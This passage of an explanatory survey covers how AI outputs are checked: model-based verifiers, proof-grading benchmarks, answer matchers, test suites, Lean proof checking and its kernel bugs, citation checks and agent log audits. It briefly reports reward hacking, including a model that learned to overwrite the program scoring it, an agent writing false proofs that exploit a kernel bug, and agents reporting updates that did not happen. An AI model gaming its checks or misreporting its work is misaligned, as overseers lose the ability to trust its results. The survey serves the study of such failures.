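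The assessment is sampled text, so a second assessment may identify an error that the first one missed. A system can take the majority verdict of several assessments, average their scores, or accept a proof only if no assessment reports an error.

The choice of rule affects both missed errors and false alarms. Suppose each of eight readings independently has a 40% chance of finding a certain error. Five or more will find it only 17% of the time, so a majority vote usually passes the proof, but at least one will find it 98% of the time. The strict rule, which rejects a proof if any reading reports an error, also accumulates false alarms. If each reading has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting an error in a correct proof, eight readings will reject it 34% of the time.

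### Training a checker to raise real objections

To train their verifier, Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. If the experts gave a proof the score s and the verifier gave it s′, the verifier's reward was

1 − |s′ − s|,

as long as its answer had the right format.

This reward does not depend on the written objections, so a verifier that gives a flawed proof a 0 because of an invented error still gets full marks. The team trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, which reads the proof and the verifier's assessment and judges whether the reported errors exist and justify the score. Multiplying the reward by the meta-verifier's score raised the average quality of the assessments from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's proof scores stayed equally accurate. These quality ratings also came from the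 meta-verifier, so part of that rise may only reflect the verifier learning to write assessments that the meta-verifier rates highly.

The meta-verifier examines only the errors that the verifier reports, so it can remove false objections but cannot catch errors that the verifier missed. This also affected the training data, because the two models replaced the human markers in the last two rounds. The verifier read each new proof several times, and the meta-verifier read each objection several times. A proof with no confirmed objection got a 1, so a flawed proof entered the training set labelled as correct if every reading missed its errors. Shao and colleagues report that the labels matched expert judgement well, but give no figure.

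In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of rewarding a verifier for its reasons as well as its verdict. When they rewarded only the verdict, the verifier accepted 32.7% of wrong proofs. When they also rewarded agreement with the experts' reasons, it accepted 27.9%, and it rejected correct proofs about as often as before (34.5% and 33.9%).

### Checkers that pass almost every step

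*Hard2Verify* tested 29 checkers on 200 solutions that strong models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) wrote to 80 recent olympiad problems. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in these solutions. They marked strictly, counting a step as wrong if it depended on an earlier mistake or used a result without enough justification, and 42% of the steps failed.

| Checker | Balanced accuracy on steps |
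|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 78.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 55.8% |

The weak checkers did poorly because they accepted nearly every step. The published scores imply that GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of the right steps but caught only 14% of the wrong ones.

The last row shows a process reward model (PRM). It scored 78.3 for finding the first wrong step on the older ProcessBench, but 37.3 for the same task on the new test, which was still the best result among the PRMs. The new test has harder problems, better generators and stricter marking, and the study doesn't separate their effects.

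Asking a model directly for the first wrong step did not always work best. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.5 when asked directly and 62.8 when it labelled every step and software picked out the first one marked wrong. The same change lowered the score of Seed-OSS-36B, a weaker open model, from 45.2 to 33.6.

### Undergraduate and doctoral proofs

Stronger models have since replaced all of these, and the proofs they check are harder. Kong and colleagues collected 888 model-written proofs for problems from university courses, doctoral qualifying exams and similar sources. Experts judged every proof and located any errors. The last column shows how often a checker both rejected a wrong proof and gave reasons that matched the experts' analysis.

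| Checker | False accepts | False rejects | Wrong proofs rejected for good reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 26.7% | 21.1% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% | 55.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 33.1% | 17.5% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.8% | 8.5% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 6.0% | 39.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.3% | 4.8% | 32.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% | 35.0% |

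The odds that a proof is right rise about threefold when GPT-5.5 accepts it, but only about 1.6-fold when Claude Opus 4.8 does. These figures are low partly because Kong and colleagues kept only proofs on which another model's repeated verdicts had disagreed, which removed the easy cases. The same checkers should do better on ordinary proofs.

In 94 of its 95 false rejections, GPT-5.5 treated a conventional omission, an equivalent wording or a harmless choice of notation as a real error. A model's strictness may also depend on how the prompt is worded. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) prompted Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the lenient models in the table, to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps" instead of asking whether a proof was correct. It classified all 21 proofs correctly, but the proofs and discussions of them were online, so its training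 data may have included them.

Among 11 models, those that wrote better proofs also caught more wrong proofs (rank correlation 0.78) but tended to accept fewer correct ones (−0.49). The comparison used the 31 problems that appeared in both of the study's tests.

### Marking with and without a model answer

Checking a solution is easier with a correct one to compare it with. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 US olympiad, producing 48 solutions that deserved between 0 and 7 points. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for identical marks and 0 for chance agreement. Large differences between marks lower it most.

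Two human experts reached 0.76. Every model tested stayed below 0.70 with the reference solution and the marking scheme, and the best model reached 0.53 without them. Most of the errors were marks that were too high. Even with the marking scheme, Kimi-K2.5 gave 2.2 points too many on average, Qwen3.5-27B 1.8 and Gemini 3 Pro 1.4, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.6 too few. Some small models did worse with the reference solution than without it because they failed to follow it.

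*TCS-Bench* (Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues, 2026) uses published proofs in the same way to mark attempts at theorems from recent computer science papers. Four calls to a cheap model, Gemini 3.1 Flash, compare each attempt with the published proof, and at least three must accept it. The results agreed with experts on more than 90 of 100 proofs. The paper describes those proofs as held out, but its account of the tuning suggests that the team tuned the prompt on the same proofs. The method needs a published proof, so it can't be used for a theorem that nobody has proved before.

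### Longer reasoning and repeated verdicts

A user with computation to spare can let the checker reason for longer or run it more often. *Hard2Verify* compared the two. gpt-oss-20b scored 70.9 at its highest reasoning setting and 59.7 at its lowest, where the score is the harmonic mean of its accuracies on correct and incorrect steps. At the lowest setting, a majority vote over 4 to 16 verdicts was not meaningfully better than a single verdict. Ospanov and colleagues also found only a small benefit from voting, with 16 verdicts raising agreement with experts by about 5% in relative terms. They sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which leaves little room for the verdicts to differ.

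The strict rule helps more than a majority vote does, but far less than it would if the readings erred independently. On a held-out set of only 94 proofs, the final verifier of Kong and colleagues accepted 23.0% of the wrong proofs with a single reading and 15.0% when all eight readings had to accept. Most of the errors that got past one reading therefore got past all eight, whereas almost none would have if the readings had erred independently at the single-reading rate. The rule was still worth using, because false rejects rose only from 18.6% to 20.6%.

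Making the model argue for different verdicts may help more than repeating the same question. Ospanov and colleagues had a model write a defence of each grade from 0 to 7, then judge over 16 rounds which defence was fairest, spending more rounds on the promising grades. Compared with a vote over 16 ordinary verdicts, this raised agreement with experts from 0.45 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.30 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which already agreed fairly well, it rose only from 0.64 to 0.66.

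### Asking a model to correct itself

The simplest generative verifier is the model that generated the answer. In 2023, several papers reported that models could improve their answers by reviewing them. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) repeated these experiments. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and answered again with the review in its context. The table gives the accuracy on GSM8K.

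| Model | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| Llama-2-70B | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

The earlier gains had come from using the answer key to stop the review as soon as the answer was right, so a model could never change a correct answer to a wrong one. GPT-4's score rose from 95.5% to 97.5% with the key, but the model isn't needed when the answers are already known. In another case, the review prompt had described the task more fully than the original prompt. When Huang and colleagues put the full description in the original prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8 and the review lowered the score to 75.1.

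The wording of the prompt also affected accuracy. After one review, Llama-2's accuracy was 58.0% when it was asked to verify and explain its answer, and 43.5% when it was told to report any serious problems. The second wording seems to have led the model to report problems whether or not there were any.

These models were not trained to review their own work. Reinforcement learning has since produced models that constantly check themselves while they reason, without being prompted. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined four open models of this kind on mathematics problems. In around a third of the steps, the models commented on their own reasoning. Many of these steps were rechecks of an earlier result, and about 85% to 95% of the rechecks only confirmed it.

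Rechecking can still be useful. If a solution contains ten rechecks and each has a 10% chance of correcting something, at least one will do so 65% of the time. To avoid unproductive rechecks, Long and colleagues built a collection of past rechecks and recorded which had found an error. When a model started a recheck similar to ones that had rarely found anything, the system inserted a short instruction to move on. This cut token use by up to 20.3% with about the same accuracy.

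Shao and colleagues went further and trained a generator to mark its own proofs. Before this training, the generator tended to call its proofs correct even when the separate verifier easily found errors. The new reward gave a weight of 0.76 to the proof's score and 0.24 to the self-assessment, which had to match the verifier's score and give sound reasons. The rewards below assume that the reasons are sound whenever the self-assessment is accurate.

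| Proof | The generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1.00 |
| Correct | 0 | 0.76 |
| Minor errors | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0.24 |
| Wrong | 1 | 0 |

A generator that can't find a proof therefore does best to report that it failed. After training, it improved its proofs by revising them until it gave itself full marks or had made eight attempts. The verifier that measured this improvement came from the same training, but the team also had experts mark the results of a larger search. In that search, the final model wrote proofs, read each one 64 times, revised the best, and stopped early once a proof passed all 64 readings. It solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam, where the best human score was 90. Every problem that the experts marked as fully solved had passed all 64 readings.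 These results show that self-checking can work when training has rewarded accurate self-assessment and the system has enough compute for thousands of readings.

### A model's own work and another model's

It is hard to measure whether a model judges its own output less accurately than others' output, because some outputs are harder to check. On *Hard2Verify*, Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst at catching errors in its own solutions. It also accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in them, compared with 85.1% of those in GPT-5's solutions. Gemini may have been lenient towards its own work, but some of its errors were also hard to see, since GPT-5 also caught the fewest wrong steps in Gemini's solutions.

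When the three generators in that study checked their own solutions, they agreed with the experts on a larger share of the steps than they had got right. *Hard2Verify* presents this as a hopeful sign that checking is easier than solving. But this is a low bar, because a checker that marked every step correct would have an agreement rate equal to the share of steps that were right.

TCS-Bench offers better evidence that another model makes a useful judge. A proof-writing system solved 54% of 300 problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 55% with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Flash then wrote eight critiques of each of Pro's proofs, and if four or fewer accepted the proof, the team submitted Flash's proof instead. This raised the score to 71.0%. At least one of the two proofs was right on 72.3% of the problems, so this method almost always selected a right proof when there was one, even though both models come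 from Google. When each model critiqued the other's proofs, the critiques ranked right proofs above wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.90.

The same study has less evidence about self-judgement. When Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted its own proof, its verdicts were unanimous 93.4% of the time, so counting them was little help in distinguishing sound proofs from flawed ones. Paparas and colleagues do not report an AUROC for self-judgement or try the selection with self-critiques, which would have made the comparison direct. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models judged proofs almost as accurately as humans but may have been less accurate on their own proofs.

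### How judges misread a rubric

Outside mathematics, a judge often works from a *rubric*, a list of things a good answer should contain. The judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used such scores to train small models to answer medical and scientific questions. They counted a criterion as wrongly credited if the judge marked it as met and three stronger models all marked it as unmet. Their 53,447 cases fall into three groups, shown here with invented criteria for a summary of the inhaler trial described earlier.

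| Error | Share of cases | Criterion | Answer that gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crediting a partly met criterion | 36.0% | Gives the 18% reduction and the exception for smokers | Gives only the 18% |
| Reading in what is only implied | 34.6% | Advises asking whether the patient smokes | Says that results vary between patients |
| Matching the topic or a related idea | 29.4% | Says that four patients left because of tremor | Says that there were some side effects |

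GPT-4o-mini, the weaker of the two training judges, made about seven times as many of these errors as gpt-oss-120b, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. Mahmoud and colleagues see these errors as a weakness of rubric judging in general. The method used to find them can't reveal every error, because it doesn't count a wrongly credited criterion if even one of the three stronger models also credits it.

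Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly marked 10.3% of all medical criteria and 19.8% of all scientific criteria as met, and wrongly marked 6.8% and 4.4% as unmet. gpt-oss-120b wrongly marked 4.8% and 5.5% as met, and 3.2% and 2.4% as unmet. Training made the problem worse with GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge. Of the medical criteria it marked as newly met, the share that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With gpt-oss-120b, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

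Careful judging did not solve the whole problem, because the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including information. Strong judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's when they used the rubric, but preferred the original's without it. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

### Confident gaps and unfamiliar theorems

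A proof that establishes only part of what it claims is the counterpart of a partly met criterion. *Hard2Verify* gives two examples that Seed-OSS-36B accepted as correct. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions were equal at a single value and then treated them as equal everywhere. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4 divided a problem into cases but dealt with only some of them. Larger models miss such gaps too. Of the 112 wrong proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted in the study by Kong and colleagues, 74 contained faulty reasoning, such as an unjustified leap or a circular argument, and 25 were incomplete or referred wrongly to earlier steps.

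GPT-5.5 rarely made the second kind of mistake in its own proofs. Of the 94 that failed, only two had it as their main fault. A model checking a proof can evidently miss errors that it would rarely make when writing one.

Theorems from outside the proof are a particular danger, because a proof can misstate one slightly or apply it where its conditions do not hold. Sun's 21 proofs concern research-level problems, and experts had found 11 valid and 10 invalid. The table gives averages over three runs.

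| Method | False accepts (of 10) | False rejects (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Codex 5.4, writing out every step | 0 | 3.0 |

The first three methods all repeatedly accepted the same flawed proof, which presented false claims about unfamiliar mathematics in a rigorous form. In the fourth method, the model has to expand every step in detail and list every outside theorem it relies on. For each theorem, it writes down the exact statement used, a proof or precise source, and why the theorem applies. A step stays open until this is complete, and the system rejects any proof with steps it can't close.

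This caught the flawed proof, but it produced only one fewer false accept than reading one sentence at a time, and one more false reject, so both methods classified 18 of the 21 proofs correctly. The three false rejects came from conventions that specialists leave unstated. In one case, Sun explains, experts in the field assume that a certain kind of group consists of matrices, while the model used the general definition, which does not guarantee this.

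A model that doesn't know a theorem's exact conditions may misapply it when writing a proof and overlook the same mistake when checking one. The checker has to look up the conditions, because rereading the proof does not supply them.

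## Tests, proof checkers and documents as external checks

External checks use evidence from outside the generator, so their errors are less likely to coincide with the generator's. However, each kind covers only a narrow property, and an output can pass while being wrong in another way.

| Checker | What goes in | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matcher | An output and a reference answer | The final answers match under the matcher's rules | Whether the reference and the reasoning are right |
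| Test suite | A program, inputs and expected results | The program gave those results on those inputs | What it does on all other inputs |
| Proof checker | A formal statement and a formal proof | The statement follows from known axioms | Whether the statement means what the user intended |
| Document check | A claim and retrieved passages | A judge found support for the claim | Whether the passages are right and the judge read them correctly |
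| Log and state check | A list of requirements, an agent's logs and the final state of its files and accounts | The record supports each requirement | Anything missing from the record or the list |

### Matching an answer to a key

Developers use answer matchers to score tests and to reward models in training. Like the software that counts votes, a matcher first extracts the final answer from the output and normalises it. It then checks whether the result is equivalent to a reference answer. It may compare the text, then the numerical values within some tolerance, and then use algebra software to check whether the two expressions are equal. Because a matcher needs a reference answer, it can't help a user whose question has no known answer.

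Suppose the reference is 1/2 and the output ends with "The answer is 0.50." If normalisation removes the full stop, the numerical comparison accepts the answer. Otherwise, the software may fail to read the number and reject a correct answer.

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, September 2026), an audit, found that such failures are common. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers, about 2,000 of them artificial, in ways that could not change their value. A matcher that rejects such a rewrite must be wrong, so nobody had to judge the results by hand.

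| Matcher | Harmless rewrites accepted |
|---|---|
| Text normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project | 95.2% |
| Three-stage cascade (text, number, algebra) | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, default setting for LaTeX formulas | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, setting for plain expressions | 53.8% |

Spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the false rejections by Math-Verify's default setting. The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites, so a model's published score can depend heavily on a setting that papers seldom report. The cascade accepted every rewrite except the 12.7% on which it crashed or ran out of time.

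Xin also tested wrong answers that differed from the reference by one. Three of the matchers rejected them all. The cascade rejected them when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one when it was 10,000 or more. The cause is a relative tolerance, which accepts an answer a for a reference r if

|a − r| ≤ 0.0001 · |r|.

For a reference of 10,000, the permitted error is exactly 1, so 10,001 passes. For 9,000 it is 0.9, so 9,001 fails. Such a tolerance suits measured quantities but not counts. The cascade accepted 16.0% of the off-by-one answers overall, but this average combines small numbers, where it accepted none, with large numbers, where it accepted all of them.

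Real outputs don't contain Xin's rewrites in the same proportions, so these percentages are not error rates in ordinary use. Gupta and Joshi collected some error rates from ordinary use. On mathematics, rule-based matchers accepted 86% to 93% of right answers on average, and at least 99% of the answers they accepted were right. On general science questions, where answers take more varied forms, the matchers accepted only 35% to 58% of right answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct.

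### Running a program on tests

A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A program that crashes or returns the wrong value fails, however convincing the code looks. But a pass shows only that the program gives the expected results on the inputs in the suite.

Suppose a program identifies leap years by checking only whether the year is divisible by 4. It gives the right result for 2023, 2024 and 2000, but the wrong one for 1900, because years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400. The program would pass a test suite that had no year like 1900.

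If a fault affects a share f of the possible inputs, n random tests all miss it with probability (1 − f)^n. A hundred tests miss a fault that affects 1% of inputs 37% of the time, and one that affects 0.01% of inputs 99% of the time. Tests aimed at exceptional cases do much better, but someone has to think of those cases. If the same model writes the program and the tests, both may omit the leap-year exception for century years. Tests can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of test-suite repair in which 61.9% of the tests written by language models were defective and rejected the reference solution.

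The gaps in test suites became widely known through HumanEval, a set of small Python problems that OpenAI published in 2021. In 2023, the EvalPlus project expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold. According to Gupta and Joshi, this lowered models' pass rates, and the maximum drop ranged from 19.3% to 28.9% depending on how many attempts each model had. EvalPlus also found errors in 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions.

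A larger test suite is not always more accurate. On MBPP, another collection of short programs, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the samples that an extended suite rejected. Researchers inspected such cases and found that only about half of the programs were wrong.

### Wrong patches in real projects

SWE-bench Verified has 500 harder tasks. In each, an agent receives a real software project and a report of a fault or missing feature. The agent writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code, and succeeds if the patched code passes hidden tests.

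Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, strengthened these tests in two stages. They first added tests for code relevant to each task that the existing tests did not exercise. Then they generated plausible but wrong patches and added tests to catch them. This strengthened the suites for 50.2% of the tasks, about 25 times as many as in earlier work. The new suites rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents that had passed the original tests. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

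In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an automatic auditor wrote new tests for each passing patch. A test counted only if the agent's patch failed it and the developers' patch passed. The auditor overturned 26.8% of the passing patches. This figure is higher than with one suite for all patches, perhaps because tests written against a particular patch are more likely to find its faults.

Both studies use the developers' patch as the standard, although a different patch can also be correct. If a report calls for an error message without giving the wording, a test that requires the developers' exact words will reject good patches. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), Yu and colleagues reviewed their new tests before the main evaluation and revised or removed those for 53 tasks because they depended on particular behaviour of the reference patch. Some of the original tests have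 the same fault. In another audit, at least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks on which models had performed inconsistently. They found tests that accepted only one implementation and tests for requirements that were not in the report. The shares of 19.8% and 26.8% could therefore be too high, or too low if the new tests still miss errors.

These agents were trying to solve the tasks, but someone looking for a wrong patch that passes can find one more often. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated attacker that found one for 28.5% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks, and for 18.4% in a single attempt. Training can have a similar effect, because it reinforces whatever passes. In one study with weak tests, the training reward rose by 8.37 points while accuracy on separate problems hardly changed. In another, a small model that could overwrite the program that scored it learned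 to do so in 99.9% of attempts, and only 1.2% of its first attempts solved the task. Running code is an external check only while the model can't alter the tests or the software that runs them.

A proof can cover all inputs. *SWE-Proof* also had models write formal specifications and prove that their patches met them. Checking these patches against a correct specification lowered the success rate by only 0.9 percentage points, averaged over three verification systems. When the models instead used EARS, a format for writing requirements in structured English, new tests lowered the success rate by 17.8 points. The final check was a proof in the first case and a search for failing tests in the second. Such a search can miss errors, so the 17.8-point drop may be an underestimate.

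### How Lean checks every inference

The proof language Lean represents a statement as a type, which describes a kind of object, and a proof as an object of that type. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Applying that function to a proof of some other statement is a type error.

A small program called the *kernel* checks that every piece of the finished proof fits in this way. People, search software and language models can find the proof by any method, because the kernel checks only the result. A language model may overlook a missing case because the conclusion is familiar, but the kernel rejects the proof for lacking a required piece, however plausible the conclusion is.

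*Algebraic World Model* (2026) tested what a Lean-based check catches by planting errors in formal proofs about simple games. The check rejected all 12 invalid proofs, but missed every error planted in the description of the games' rules, as well as theorems about the wrong goal. Six other theorems were true but empty, because their conditions could never hold or they applied to no starting positions. Lean accepts such theorems, but a separate audit of the statements flagged all six.

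Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, groups the ways an accepted proof can still mislead. The formal statement may differ from the intended one, as described earlier for claimcheck. The proof may bypass the kernel, for example by adding an axiom, or the checking software may be faulty.

Even the collections of statements that researchers use to test provers contain errors. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) ran automatic checks over several such collections, flagged 4,833 possible problems and confirmed 399 of them by proof. Some of the checks look for values that disprove a theorem, and others for assumptions that can't all be true.

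### Added axioms and faulty kernels

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Nearly all formal mathematics in Lean uses the same three axioms. A proof that adds another is only as reliable as that axiom. An unfinished proof also shows up as an added axiom, because Lean fills the gap with a placeholder called "sorry". The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes four levels of checking.

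| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Tick marks in the editor | The kernel accepted this theorem, given everything it relies on |
| List of axioms | Reveals gaps and added axioms anywhere in the proof |
| lean4checker | Sends the stored proofs through the kernel again, to catch theorems that bypassed it |
| comparator | Compares the theorem with a trusted copy of the statement, builds the proof in isolation and can run several kernels |

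The guide classes AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as potentially malicious, and recommends comparator whenever a proof may be malicious.

A fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows why the tick marks are not enough. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, the security company Trail of Bits (2026) built the proof on a mismatch between two ways of running the same text operation. The operation returned an empty text under Lean's logical definition but a full sentence when compiled. Together these results "prove" that an empty text is not empty, and any statement, including the theorem, follows from that contradiction. The editor showed the usual tick marks, but the list of axioms contained a fourth entry, recording that the proof trusted the compiler. Lean's developers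 have since corrected the mismatch.

Faults in the kernel are more serious because no list of axioms reveals them. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. The official kernel accepted it because the kernel skipped a check on part of a definition. The developers explain in a report, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* on the site Tildes, that the proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel written in another programming language, by exploiting an unrelated bug. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the official kernel's fault because its developer had copied that part of the design. The Lean Language Reference's notes on *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* warn that the bug could also defeat comparator. The developers had a correction ready an hour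 after the bug was reported.

The next month's release corrected several more faults (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)*). OpenAI's internal models found one of them, and an agent wrote two false proofs that exploited it. Nanoda rejected both proofs. For a different fault, nanoda and the official kernel both accepted the same false proof. Independent kernels therefore sometimes fail together, though far less often than copies of one kernel would.

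A model that simply reasons badly is very unlikely to trigger faults like these. To trigger the July bug, for example, a program had to send a specially built definition straight to the kernel. The danger is greater when someone is looking for such a bug, or when training rewards a model for anything that Lean accepts.

### Proofs too long to read

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the points where a function closely tied to the prime numbers equals zero. The proof has 17 million lines. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They based this on four findings:

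- Experts had already vetted the formal statement, which belongs to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same proof file.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

None of this required anyone to follow the argument, and that led to a dispute. A critic, Nielsen, pointed out that one condition in the proof, supposedly about geometry, was defined as always true, and concluded that the whole proof was empty. Schiller compiled the code in about 52 hours and traced all 1,478,219 definitions and theorems the result depends on. Nielsen was right about the condition, but the theorem was stated correctly and used only the three standard axioms.

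Schiller explains why an empty step does no harm by itself. Suppose a certificate contains two facts, one trivial and the other 5 = 2 + 3. A proof that uses the second fact is valid regardless of the first. The kernel certifies that the conclusion follows, but not that the intermediate definitions describe anything interesting or help a reader understand why the theorem is true.

Checking at this scale can also reveal errors in mathematics that experts accepted long ago. A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Every finite group breaks down into *simple* groups, and the classification of finite simple groups lists them all. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

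In October 2026, the company Axiom published a complete Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups, described in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). Its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Most of the problems found in the existing literature were minor, such as misprints, errors in tables and omitted conditions, but 34 departures from the published record were noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the classification relies on. Cureton and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, report a flaw in a published argument for the theorem and prove it another way.

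The classification itself still holds. An expert who reads a proof with a missing condition can often supply it without noticing, which is one way errors stay in print for decades. Lean can't supply a missing condition, so the agents had to state it or find a different argument. The kernel checked this new proof, not the articles, some of which remain wrong as printed.

### Checking claims against documents

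Most factual statements can't be run or formally proved. To check them, a system can look for documents that support or contradict them. It does this in three steps:

1. Split the text into claims that make sense by themselves. "It opened in 1937" becomes "The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937".
2. Search for passages that bear on each claim.
3. Have a language model or a classifier decide whether the passages support the claim, contradict it or leave it open.

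Each step adds errors. If the first step links "it" to the wrong bridge, a true statement becomes a false claim. If the search finds decisive evidence for 90% of claims and the judge reads 90% of that evidence correctly, 81% of claims get a sound verdict. If errors are independent, all ten verdicts on a ten-claim text will be sound only 12% of the time.

Judging is difficult even when the evidence is at hand, as HalluTree's errors on claims from Wikipedia showed.

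A claim may fail the check because its source is missing, wrong or misread. The examples below use the invented inhaler trial, which found no benefit in patients who smoked.

| Problem | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing source | "The inhaler is safe during pregnancy", with no reference | Asking for evidence for every claim, not only those with a reference |
| Wrong source | A reference to a trial that does not exist or that tested another inhaler | Finding the document and checking its subject |
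| Misread source | A reference to the right trial for a benefit in smokers | Comparing the claim with the passage, including its conditions |

A claim may be true even when a check finds no source for it, since the support may be hard to find in the documents searched. Misreading a source is the hardest error to catch, because the reference is real and concerns the right subject.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, found that checking references exposed none of the main errors in a small set of proofs. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, by then an older model, write eight proofs for three research questions. All eight were wrong or incomplete. A program extracted the 22 references and searched for each one online, counting it as found if an author's surname or at least half the words of the title matched. It found 16. The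 other six remained uncertain, and none was confirmed as invented.

Yet every proof relied on at least one important claim that it did not justify. In one, the model called a false statement about two probability distributions "a fundamental result" and gave no source. The rest of the argument followed correctly from it. In another, the model applied a real formula to a case that the formula does not cover. Searching for the reference can't reveal either mistake, because the false statement has no reference and the formula has a good one. The search also accepted a paper listed with the wrong initials for one of its authors.

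Banerjee and Bhattacharjee built a second check for missing sources. It looks for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument", then asks a language model whether the sentence makes an important claim without support. All five claims it flagged were real problems, but they came from only four of the eight proofs. The other four proofs misapplied a result without using any of these phrases. To catch these errors, a checker would have to compare each theorem's conditions with the situation in the proof, as the strictest method in Sun's study of research-level proofs does.

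Document checks are only partly external. The documents come from outside the generator, but a language model usually chooses the search terms and interprets the results, and it may share the generator's misunderstanding. The documents are also likely to contain common misconceptions, since models learn misconceptions from similar texts.

### Checking an agent against its logs

An AI agent usually ends a long task with a report of what it did. The model generates this report like any other text, and can write "I updated the file" whether or not the update worked. Better evidence comes from the *log*, which records every action and the response to it, and the *final state*, which consists of the files, messages and accounts as the agent left them.

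*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to track a user's February spending and update a report on savings for a house. The agent replies only that it has updated the report. The list of requirements has 30 entries.

| Requirement | Where the evidence is | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The savings goal in the budget is $20,000 | Final state | The budget contains $20,000 |
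| The Amazon total in the report matches the account data | Final state and log | The report has $1,147, but the account data gave $1,832.48 |
| The agent consulted the Chase bank account before reporting the total | Log | The lookup came first |

Someone checking the report needs both its final state and the log, because the wrong total of $1,147 looks normal in the report, and the log alone isn't enough to tell what the report finally contained.

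Their system, Sauron, divides the work to keep a language model from accepting claims without checking them. One model searches the log and the final state for evidence and proposes claims, each with the exact location of its source. Ordinary software compares simple values, such as the $20,000, with what is stored at that location. Claims that need interpretation go to a separate model call, which sees only the claim and the passage. If the cited source does not exist, the system rejects the claim. The last step accepts a verdict on a requirement only if confirmed claims support it. If a requirement is still undecided when the search budget runs out, the system counts it as unmet.

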